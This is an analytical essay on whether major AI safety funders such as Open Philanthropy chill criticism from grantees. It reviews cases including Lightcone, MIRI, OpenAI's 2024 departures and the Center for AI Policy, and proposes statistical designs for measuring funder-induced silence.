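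The more serious loss came in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas and Habryka reported that Lightcone could no longer get any money through Open Philanthropy. He believed the foundation had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions. Replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz accepted that he had acted in "broad strokes". He said he couldn't know every grantee but felt responsible for them all, and he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community around LessWrong. The hosts of a later podcast with Habryka note in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) that Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous and readers have to identify them from context.

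That reads more like a funder wanting to leave a community than retaliating against one critic. Habryka's own list of groups that could no longer get the money supports this reading, because it includes summer programmes for talented students, which are unlikely targets for revenge.

Yet criticism did play some part. Moskovitz said he wanted to fund fewer areas, and would not explain particular decisions, because extra information gave people more to attack. He meant effective altruists, who in his experience would "give an inch, fight a mile". So arguments with critics may have helped to narrow what he was willing to fund, even though he singled nobody out. Comparing Lightcone with its neighbours would not reveal this, because they lost their funding too.

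In the same thread, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" on people at Open Philanthropy, though he was relying on Habryka's impression of how they felt. He said he hadn't intended the effect and would try to reduce it. As far as he knew, nobody had been fired over the disagreement. It is unusual for a donor to agree that his decisions had this effect, but his agreement would be stronger evidence if he had observed the effect himself.

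Habryka kept criticising after losing the money, but this doesn't show whether the loss made him franker. In the 2025 podcast he argued that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation had tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record a reply but sent a written one. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka went further, saying he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even allowing for the donor's constraints, though he was much less sure of that. Another commenter objected that reputation was too simple an explanation, since Moskovitz had also described feeling morally responsible for grants he had no time to examine.

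By 2026 Habryka was planning a new funding platform. In a conversation with Manifund founder Austin Chen, he criticised Coefficient Giving for no longer publishing much of its reasoning, and called Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund too risk-averse. Moskovitz and Tallinn still backed the platform. The July launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively lists $10 million from Tallinn for the first round, on condition that others match it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz, roughly a fifth of the listed total. It also lists $10 million from Moskovitz over the first year if the round goes well.

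Someone who believed that Moskovitz cuts off everyone who attacks him would not have expected this. But there are three reasons not to make too much of it:

- **The money is mostly for other people.** Lightcone charges a standard fee of 3 per cent, which would come to $150,000 on $5 million.
- **Moskovitz keeps control of his share.** Each funder decides where its own money goes, and can withdraw before the round closes. Joining therefore doesn't oblige him to support the groups he stopped funding in 2024.
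- **He already wanted something like it.** In 2024 he told Habryka that they agreed on the need for more varied funding, and that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged work on it.

Habryka may also be one of the valuable few who can criticise safely. He runs a forum that much of the field reads, and he had support from Tallinn. A junior researcher with one grant and no other donor might see only that an outspoken person lost his funding for at least two years.

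### The size of MIRI's grant

A funder can also express disapproval by giving less. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to do technical research on AI risk, but granted it $500,000 instead. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it chose the amount partly to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

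Open Philanthropy's doubts were mostly about MIRI's research. It had asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers, and one of its own staff spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work amounted to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the papers were unlikely to impress reviewers without more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's unusual pessimism about AI in its favour, because it wanted the field to include people with different views. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date, so the amount was small only compared with what Open Philanthropy might have given.

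One of Open Philanthropy's complaints did concern MIRI's public communication. It thought MIRI was often undiplomatic, and that this made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risks. A grantee reading this could reasonably decide to be more tactful. But the complaint was about how MIRI addressed other researchers, not about criticism of Open Philanthropy.

The message may also have reached other donors. Four days before the end of its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $1.02 million that year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, but it had planned on $1.6 million to $2 million. One of its staff worried that donors were relying on Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or had taken Open Philanthropy's actions as a hint to give less. Nobody established which, if either, was true. If a large funder's doubts spread to other donors in this way, a critic could lose more money than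 the funder itself withholds.

A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement. With further awards in 2019 and 2020, its general support for MIRI came to about $14.6 million.

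In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky described a different kind of pressure. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the views of two of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, represented the outlook that would control MIRI's chances of funding, and that MIRI should therefore address its case to those premises. This is one person's memory of a spoken conversation, and it fits poorly with the claim about hundreds of dissenting grantees, though a funder could support many dissenters and still make it harder for them to qualify. If Yudkowsky remembers correctly, he is describing selection, which could lead to chilling if applicants started to profess premises they did not hold.

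### What a proper count would need

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of critics' and non-critics' grants in AI safety. The public evidence consists of a few well-documented cases, which each side chose to support its argument.

To count lost grants properly, researchers would start with a full list of grantees on a given date. They would record when each critic's criticism appeared and whether it was aimed at the grantmaker, the donor or a particular decision. They would then follow critics and comparable non-critics for several years, noting who reapplied, how much they asked for, how much they got and who paid. They would have to report the results both with and without adjusting for areas the funder had stopped funding, since the adjustment could hide a real penalty for criticism.

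Most of this check can be done from public sources, but rejected applications are not public. Coefficient Giving could let an outside researcher see them in confidence, along with any reasons its staff wrote down at the time. Those notes would help show whether an application was rejected because the proposal was weak or because the applicant was unwelcome. They would be less useful if staff avoided recording awkward reasons, or never put forward grants they expected the donor to refuse.

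Even with full access, a study may find too few critics to show whether they lose their grants more often. It would need about 80 critics and 80 similar non-critics to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the renewal rate from 80 to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. AI safety may not have 80 grantees who have publicly criticised their main funder.

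## Checking which topics go quiet

Counting critics' grants works only if there are enough critics, and there are few when researchers are afraid to speak. We can avoid that problem by comparing what the same researchers write on topics where the funder has a stake and on topics where it has none. If they argue freely about most things but go silent on topics where the funder has a preference, fear becomes a more likely explanation.

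But people also stay quiet about things they find hard. Someone with no idea whether a computer program could suffer may never mention the question, whoever pays their salary. So the topics have to vary in both sensitivity and difficulty.

| Topic | If only chilling matters | If only difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, funder has no stake | People speak | People speak |
| Hard, funder has no stake | People speak | People stay quiet |
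| Easy, funder-sensitive | People stay quiet | People speak |
| Hard, funder-sensitive | People stay quiet | People stay quiet |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. Silence about a subject that is both hard and sensitive, such as the moral status of AI systems, is therefore weak evidence by itself. A question that is sensitive but easy might be whether a funder gave its grantees enough notice before cutting them off, since answering it takes no expertise.

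Researchers probably comment less both when a topic is hard and when the funder has a stake in it. Suppose a group of researchers posts 40 comments in a year on an easy control topic, 16 on a hard control topic, 20 on an easy sensitive topic and 8 on a hard sensitive one. Difficulty reduces comments by 60 per cent on both the control and sensitive topics, and sensitivity halves them at either level of difficulty. Someone who compared only the easy control topic with the hard sensitive one would find an 80 per cent drop and wrongly attribute all of it to the funder.

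Agreement could still explain the halving, since people who like a decision have less to say about it. Older comments can identify some of the people who disagreed before the funder took a position. If a researcher spent 2022 arguing for more insect welfare funding, then stopped mentioning insects once the funder dropped the cause, that silence is more informative than the silence of someone who never raised the subject.

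### Rating topics and choosing controls

Raters should score how sensitive each position is before they see how often the topic is discussed. Otherwise they may call a topic sensitive because it is quiet, and then cite the quiet as evidence of fear. They could read the funder's public statements up to a chosen date and judge how likely it would have seemed to a grantee that taking a particular position would cost them funding. Rating positions works better than rating whole subjects, because opposing positions on a subject can carry different risks. If the funder has just stopped paying for shrimp welfare work, calling that work a waste of money carries little risk, so fear of losing funding should mainly silence people who want the support restored.

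Some of the raters should be people who have held grants, because outsiders easily guess wrong. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, many people on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed it was avoiding bad publicity. One commenter pointed out that recent bad press had mostly concerned areas the foundation was keeping. A rater working from newspaper coverage would therefore have marked the wrong topics. Dustin Moskovitz objected to the emphasis on publicity, and said his energy, attention and political influence were limited too.

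A control topic should also appear in the same places as the sensitive one, interest the same people, and have risen and fallen with it before the funder changed anything. Two obvious choices fail in this case:

- **Chicken welfare, as a control for insect welfare.** The farm animal budget stayed the same, and money from the dropped farm animal work was to go to the rest of that programme. Chicken campaigners may therefore have gained from the same decision.
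- **Macrostrategy, as a control for digital minds.** Macrostrategy is research on what will shape humanity's long-run future. An update in October 2025 implied that Good Ventures had been restricting this work as well.

### Good Ventures' changes in 2024 and 2025

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced the withdrawal on the forum on 14 June 2024 in *An update from Good Ventures*, adding that Good Ventures would also, by default, stop expanding into new causes. Good Ventures said the affected work made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

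In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that the foundation had reopened some areas. These changes are the best natural experiment available, because some subjects changed status on known dates while people on the same forum kept discussing subjects whose status had not changed.

| Topic | From 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern) | Berger named it as an area Good Ventures did not plan to fund | Open again |
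| Wild animal and invertebrate welfare | Dropped, according to commenters | Not mentioned |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | Restricted, though nobody published a start date | Wider range considered, case by case |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Some work apparently restricted | Wider range considered, case by case |

Good Ventures did not publish a list of affected topics with its announcement. When people asked for one, other commenters answered as best they knew, so researchers had to guess which topics were affected. A study should sort topics by what grantees believed at the time, then check whether the result changes if it sorts them by what the foundation later said.

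The partial reopening allows a second test. If the foundation's attitude had been keeping people quiet, comment on digital minds should have recovered after October 2025, while comment on wild animals, which the update did not mention, should not have. Open Philanthropy did not consider the update very large, because it was already working more with other donors. Interest in digital minds could also have grown because AI systems became more capable, but if the foundation had been keeping people quiet, the recovery should be larger among those who depended on it.

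By September 2026, it had become unclear whether invertebrate welfare was still a closed subject. Smith told Berger in an interview that Coefficient Giving supported shrimp welfare, and Berger defended funding causes that seem weird but didn't say whose money paid for the shrimp work. A study that treated the subject as closed throughout 2026 could be wrong.

A funder can also stop funding a subject without disliking what people say about it. Moskovitz wrote that after long thought he was still not convinced that insects should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and that he would prefer a donor who felt strongly to take over. He included digital minds in his circle of moral concern and hoped someone else would fund them. A grantee who read those comments might feel free to discuss either subject. But Moskovitz also said he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a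 platform for somebody he loathed. That could make a conference organiser careful about whom to invite, even though no list of dropped causes mentions controversial speakers.

In the same discussion, Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's reading of people at Open Philanthropy, that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect. This is a reason to count comments by the grantmaker's staff separately, but it isn't direct evidence about grantees. Habryka offered to message Moskovitz about any chilling effects he noticed over the following months and years. If he did, those messages could date particular silences more reliably than later memories.

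The discussion is some evidence against a general silence, since people questioned the donor about digital minds, animals and his reasons, and he answered. But one commenter described what Open Philanthropy's staff had been told, and would not reveal any sources and wanted to keep the account anonymous. A count of comments should therefore record which ones are under real names. If a topic drew 40 comments both before and after a funder's decision, but the number under real names fell from 38 to 25, the total would not show the change.

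### Measuring the drop

A method called difference-in-differences compares the change on the affected topics with the change on control topics over the same period. Take an invented case in which comments on the dropped topics fall from 40 to 20 in a year, while comments on the controls fall from 40 to 36. The result is

(20 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −16.

The controls suggest that the dropped topics would have lost four comments anyway, perhaps because the forum was getting quieter, which leaves 16 lost comments to explain.

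Subtraction works here because both sets of topics started with the same number of comments. If the controls had started with ten times as many and fallen from 400 to 360, subtraction would give +20, as though the dropped topics had done better. Ratios avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the controls. The dropped topics kept 50 per cent of their comments and the controls kept 90 per cent, so the dropped topics had 44 per cent fewer comments than expected.

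Even a drop this large could be due to chance. If people posted independently of one another, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of 72 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. With twice as many comments in every group, it would run from a fall of 66 per cent to a fall of 9 per cent. But people do not post independently, since one heated thread can produce 30 comments in an afternoon. Counting the number of different people who commented is safer than counting comments.

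The count should include opinions that nobody was paid to write. When a funder leaves a field, research groups close, and their papers, talks and job advertisements stop even if nobody is afraid to speak. Forum comments and personal blog posts depend less on money, though people who change jobs may also stop posting. Suppose 10 of the original 40 comments on the dropped topics, and 4 of the 40 on the controls, came from people who later stopped posting about anything. Without those people, comments fall from 30 to 20 on the dropped topics and stay at 36 on the controls, so 10 comments are missing instead of 16. Some of the excluded people may have stopped posting out of fear, so a study should report both figures.

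People can also switch from the dropped topics to the controls. If 5 of the 36 later comments on the controls came from people who would otherwise have written about the dropped topics, the controls would have ended at 31 without that shift. The dropped topics would then be 11 comments short instead of 16.

Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it announced the change, so the period before the change should end several months before June 2024. The announcement set off a burst of comments on the subjects the foundation was leaving, and one commenter mentioned that the forum would soon hold a debate week on digital minds. Including the weeks of the burst or the debate could hide a later silence. A useful check is to run the same calculation on two earlier years when the funder changed nothing. If that also produces a gap of 16, the method is picking up ordinary variation.

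A gap that survived these checks could still come from discouragement rather than fear, since people have less reason to argue for a cause when nobody has money to act on it. Counting comments by topic would help to tell the two apart. Discouraged people would probably write less about every aspect of insect welfare, whereas frightened people would mainly stop arguing that the foundation was wrong to leave. The forum's comments are public and dated, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

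### Criticism of AI companies

Some researchers suspected that Open Philanthropy also had a stake in what people said about Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, he cited the marriage as a reason to remove any doubt about his role in its grants. Fortune (2025) later reported that Anthropic had hired him. Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, also moved to Anthropic that November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote only for himself.

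The donors also had money in the company. Forbes reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Returns would then go to philanthropy, but the couple could still have more to give if Anthropic did well. Berger told Smith in 2026, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

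These ties make criticism of Anthropic a funder-sensitive topic, because a grantee could reasonably expect it to be unwelcome. There is less evidence that anyone held back. One commenter on LessWrong had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies, for fear of hurting Anthropic. The commenter was relaying this second-hand, named nobody and described no particular case.

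Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made a related accusation in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). She said Coefficient Giving did not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her complaint is about who gets grants, and she made it openly, under her own name. The article is also a small counterexample to funder-induced silence, because Transformer printed the accusation and described Coefficient Giving's links with Anthropic even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

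Luke Muehlhauser's collection of staff and grantees criticising AI companies offers more material, though he called it a "convenience sample". It has 32 links, including two to journalists included by mistake. The other 30 are 27 social media posts from 16 accounts, one longer forum post, a safety index that grantees helped to grade, and an open letter that grantees signed. One person wrote six of the 27 posts. The collection shows that some people with Open Philanthropy's money could publicly criticise AI companies. It doesn't show how common this was, because Muehlhauser did not say how many people his colleague could have included. Sixteen accounts would be 8 per cent of 200 people, but less than 2 per cent of 1,000.

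He also didn't sort the criticism by company, and people protecting Anthropic in particular could still criticize OpenAI freely. The forum post discusses Anthropic's own research, so the collection includes at least one critical piece about the company. A fuller test would compare how often grantees and people with no link to the funder criticize each company. Suppose grantees write 60 critical posts about OpenAI and 15 about Anthropic, while the second group writes 80 and 40. OpenAI may have given everyone more to complain about, which is why the test needs the second group. That group wrote one post about Anthropic for every two about OpenAI, and at that rate grantees would have written 30 about Anthropic. Either fear or the selection of grantees who like Anthropic could account for the missing 15.

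By late 2026, criticism of Anthropic was easy to find in the AI safety field. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that prominent people in the field openly broke with the company before it listed its shares. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. But former employees and protesters are not a sample of grantees, and we can't tell from Adler's remark how many of those researchers would say the same in public.

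*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report. METR had less to lose than many groups because it refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

Anthropic's staff are also becoming possible funders. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. If their stakes are unchanged, the pledges would be worth about $100 billion at the company value of about $1 trillion that Nolan gives for late November. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations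 for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company from outside. Even a researcher with no connection to Coefficient Giving may therefore have a reason to be careful about what they say about Anthropic.

Researchers can compare what people said about Anthropic before and after two dates in 2026. In February it let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and on 19 November its shares began trading. Google or Meta would be a better control than OpenAI, whose foundation is also becoming a large funder. Anthropic also gave people more to criticise over the same period. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, in the same month as the share sale. Total criticism could therefore rise even if people hoping for donations said less. Comparing groups with different funding rules would help. METR refuses money from AI companies,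 the research group Epoch AI accepts it, and several others, including the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, have no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

### Silence for another reason

People sometimes hide a view because they think publishing it would do harm. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take seriously the idea that very powerful AI might arrive soon, but insisted on confidentiality. As the commenter remembered it, they feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

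If that memory is right, a test for chilling could easily have gone wrong. Open Philanthropy cared about the subject, and some people close to it were quiet in public but said something different in private, yet fear of losing a grant need not have been the reason. Silence from worry about starting a race should fade once everyone already knows that AI is important, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, whereas silence from fear of a funder should last as long as people need its money. If the worry about a race was the reason, researchers who shared it but had no tie to Open Philanthropy should also have kept quiet.

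The commenter wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they could not share. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Anyone who posts the code now and the text later can show that they had written the text by the time they posted the code. A grantee with an unwelcome opinion could post a hash of it and later give investigators a dated record.

Publication dates alone can suggest a silence that never happened. Open Philanthropy published a report pointing to faster AI progress about two months after ChatGPT's release, so a cynic might suppose that it had held the report back until such views became respectable. In a discussion of the timing, someone heavily involved in the work said that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021, and that its author spent the following year adding features and answering reviewers. Another participant doubted that a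 large, badly run organisation could have reversed a policy of suppression and published such a polished report in two months.

That participant had also worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and remembered asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion. The staff member declined to give one because the organisation did not want grantees fitting their beliefs to its own. This would help if researchers stopped trying to please the funder, but it could also leave them guessing at its views, which might be worse than knowing them.

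### Effects measured elsewhere

Research in other fields shows how people react when a subject becomes risky. Joanna Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 American health researchers and surveyed 82 whose government grants had drawn public criticism as a waste of taxpayers' money. The National Institutes of Health, which had awarded the grants, defended all of them and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the researchers said they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. About 10 per cent said the attack had made them more committed to the research.

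This is good evidence that researchers can remain afraid even when their funder supports them, which weakens any argument that a funder's tolerance proves nobody is afraid. But Kempner relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. The researchers also feared politicians, not just the funder, so her percentages are a poor guide to how many AI safety grantees hold back.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used records of behaviour instead. It compared how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began reporting Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. Readership dropped suddenly, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Penney took the subjects from terms that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media, so his choice did not depend on which articles had lost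 readers. He also compared them with articles on less worrying subjects, in case readers were losing interest in Wikipedia or in the news generally. A study of the forum would need a similar design, although Wikipedia readers have no grants to lose.

Recent cases from American research funding are closer to grantmaking. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied academic economists after the US government's "blacklist" of undesirable words came out in early 2025. Economists at universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF) sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts, especially in content about gender, race and the environment. Because the government had chosen the words and the date, the economists' later behaviour could not influence which topics counted as sensitive. Good Ventures published no comparable list, and a private foundation leaving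 a few small areas is a much weaker threat than a government's disapproval.

Counts based only on successful grants are harder to interpret. BMJ Group describes a 2025 study of 17,701 award abstracts that found a 25 per cent relative fall in diversity-related words in newly awarded NIH grants between January 2024 and June 2025. Applicants may have cut the words, or the agency may have rejected more of the applications that used them. Both happen in practice, and some researchers said that NIH officials had told them to remove such language.

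Researchers can also avoid a term while still studying the subject. According to GovExec (2026), NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. Those counts give a fall of 83 per cent, although the article reports 77. Part of the fall came from the agency approving fewer climate grants, and part apparently came from applicants choosing safer wording. A count of "digital minds" could mislead in the same way, because researchers avoiding the phrase could write about "AI welfare" or "moral patienthood" instead. The search terms should include such substitutes from the start. Shifts from one term to another should be counted separately, because careful wording can be a sign of caution even when researchers still express the same opinion.

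## Comparing what people say before and after they leave a funded role

Another approach is to compare what the same people say before and after they stop depending on a funder's money. Suppose a researcher says nothing critical during four years on a grant, then criticizes the funder a month after a university hires her. Fear could explain her earlier silence, but selection alone could not, because she is the same person the funder chose. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the money from the effects of everything else that changes when someone leaves a job.

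### Finding the leavers and reading what they said

The list should include everyone who left, whether or not they mentioned the funder. Old staff pages and grant lists can supply the names. Farewell posts are a poor starting point, because people write them when they have something to say. Suppose 100 people leave and 30 later write about the funder, 25 of them critically. Critics are 83 per cent of those who wrote, but only 25 per cent of those who left.

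The exit date to use for each leaver is when they knew they no longer needed the funder's money, which is often not their last day of work. Someone who accepts a university job in March and starts in June stopped depending on the funder in March. A grantee who receives a last payment in June but plans to reapply in the autumn still depends on the funder after that payment.

Researchers then collect what each person said about the funder in equal periods before and after they left the role. One researcher removes names, dates and references to the person's job, and shuffles the statements. Two others classify each statement as critical, favourable or neutral without knowing which period it comes from. They should record praise as well as criticism, because someone who does more of both after leaving is just talking more about the funder.

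The comparison group consists of people who changed jobs in the same years but kept the same funder, perhaps by moving from one of its grantees to another. Here is an invented example:

| | Made critical statements before | Made critical statements after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who left the funder's money | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| 100 people who changed jobs but kept the funder | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

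The second group's rise estimates how much of the first group's rise would have happened anyway, because of a new job or a scandal that year. Subtracting it, as in the difference-in-differences calculation for topics, leaves 10 points to explain. If none of the earlier critics fell silent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. With 40 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from roughly −3 to 23 points, so there might be no effect.

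If the 10 points do come from lost fear, then 10 of the 100 leavers had criticised the funder openly while they needed its money, and another 10 had kept quiet until they no longer needed it. At least half of the dissenters would therefore have been silent while funded. The share may be different among people who stay, since those who disagree with a funder are probably more likely to leave.

### What else changes when someone leaves

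Some leavers may criticise the funder because they are angry with it. Suppose 20 of the 100 left because the funder had just refused to renew their grants, and the number of critics among them rose from 2 to 12. Among the other 80, the number rose from 8 to 13, or from 10 to about 16 per cent. That rise is only about a point larger than the rise among people who kept the funder, so nearly all of the unexplained rise comes from the 20 with a grievance. Some of them may have hidden the same opinion for years, but we can't tell that from the timing of their criticism.

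A real change of mind can also cause the exit. A researcher may decide in the winter that the funder's strategy is wrong, resign in the spring and say so in the summer. She criticises the funder only after leaving, but she hid her disagreement for a few months at most. Private notes from the previous year would help distinguish her case from a longer silence, since they would contain the objection only if she already held it then.

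Someone who moves to a rival organisation may please new colleagues by criticising the old funder, so it helps to look separately at people who went to universities or left the field. People between jobs also have more time to write. If that is the only change, they should write more about everything, and criticism of the funder should remain about the same share of their output.

Some people stay cautious after they leave, which can hide a real effect. People who leave one of Coefficient Giving's grants but stay in AI safety may well need another. Suppose half of the leavers expect to reapply and remain as cautious as before. A rise of 20 points among the other half would then appear as a rise of only 10 points overall. Leavers may also keep quiet to protect friends whom the funder still pays, or because they signed a legal agreement.

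The best evidence of funder-induced silence comes from people who left without a grievance, say they held the critical view all along, and can show something they wrote at the time, such as a dated email to a friend. Such people will be rare even if fear is common, because few frightened people keep a record of what they didn't say. But one of them is still stronger evidence than several critics who had just lost a grant.

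### Legislators who cannot run again

Political scientists have tested how politicians behave when they no longer need re-election. Term limits are useful for this because the law sets the exit date, so the exit can't be the result of a grievance or a change of mind. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, 2022) covers about 6,000 American state legislators, roughly 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes. Legislators who could not run again sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes, but there was little evidence that they shifted their ideological positions.

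A small change among former grantees, or none, would therefore not be surprising, but it would not prove that they had been free to speak. Voters may have chosen legislators who already agreed with them, as a funder may choose grantees who already agree with it, and some legislators may have been hoping for another office. As with the fall in effort, people who leave a funder may say less about it because it is no longer part of their work, and this could cancel out a real gain in candour.

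Fixed-term fellowships are the closest thing to term limits in AI safety. They end on a date the fellow knew from the start, so the ending itself gives little reason for resentment. Fellows who went on to jobs that don't depend on grants would make a better sample than people who resigned or lost their funding.

### OpenAI in 2024

The 2024 departures from OpenAI are better documented than any exit from a grant, although OpenAI was an employer rather than a funder. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May. Within days he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

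He seems to have said in public what he had previously said only inside the company. But the shortage of computing power was also a grievance, and before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a competitor. His resignation posts can't show how long he had held the view, though internal messages from 2023 could.

Other people who left were less free to speak. On 17 May Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. About a week after the report, OpenAI released most former staff from the promise.

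Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, refused to sign the agreement, although he had about $1.7 million at stake. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, did sign. Once OpenAI released him, he wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. Anyone who assumed he was free to speak from his last day at work could have mistaken his silence during that year for satisfaction.

On 4 June, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies not to enforce bans on criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against staff who speak publicly when other channels have failed. Eleven of the signatories were from OpenAI. All four who still worked there withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. If leaving made no difference to who stayed anonymous, a split this extreme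 would happen only about once in 22 times. The split doesn't show how many others held back, because it covers only people who chose to sign. But it suggests that leaving made it easier to speak openly, and the two anonymous leavers suggest that it did not remove every reason for caution.

People who leave a funded role may not be free to speak until later. Hilton's equity kept him quiet after he left, and the hope of another grant could do the same to a researcher. Investigators should ask to see any agreements that leavers signed. No comparable clause appears to have been found in an AI safety grant, but OpenAI's clause was hard to discover because signing it meant promising not to mention it.

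The OpenAI case is a less reliable guide to how strong the pressure on grantees is. Few former grantees have a million dollars that the funder could still take away. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers could find well-paid work at a competitor, while a grantee who breaks with the dominant funder may have to leave the field.

### Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. In May 2025 Green-Lowe began a series on the Effective Altruism Forum with an appeal for money. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 left, and would have to lay off its whole team at the end of the month.

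CAIP had stopped operating by the time the seventh and last post appeared in June. The last two posts criticised the five largest AI safety grantmakers. Green-Lowe estimated that these grantmakers had the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with experience of political advocacy, and suggested that this biased them towards research. He also argued that they judged applications by informal impressions and should have used written criteria and scores instead.

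The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) does not appear to have had any Open Philanthropy money, so this is probably not a case of someone speaking out after losing a funder. CAIP said at its launch that its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, the programme that Habryka's organisation ran in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported it. Open Philanthropy had decided against a grant by about April 2025, so Green-Lowe lost the hope of getting its money. People can also stay quiet because they hope for a grant, but a study should count refused applicants separately from former grantees.

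He also had an obvious grievance. By his account, several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour call. In 2025 eight funders and individuals turned CAIP down, and he wrote that none of them had any specific criticism they could share. Open Philanthropy did give some reasons in an email he later published, including doubts about CAIP's political skill and lobbying record, but it gave no scores or benchmarks.

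Much of Green-Lowe's criticism was about how funders had handled these refusals, so that part couldn't have been an old opinion he was finally free to express. He also wrote that he had never known what donors expected of CAIP, even when he was building it up, but he didn't describe hiding an objection. A private complaint from 2023 or 2024 would be evidence that he had hidden one.

Green-Lowe had already promised in the first post to end the series with the institutional problems behind the shortage of money for advocacy, so the harsher criticism in later posts may not reflect growing freedom as CAIP's hopes faded. The series was also partly CAIP's own work. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, which announced that the group was winding down, listed Green-Lowe's case for funding advocates among the projects staff had completed in their last normal week.

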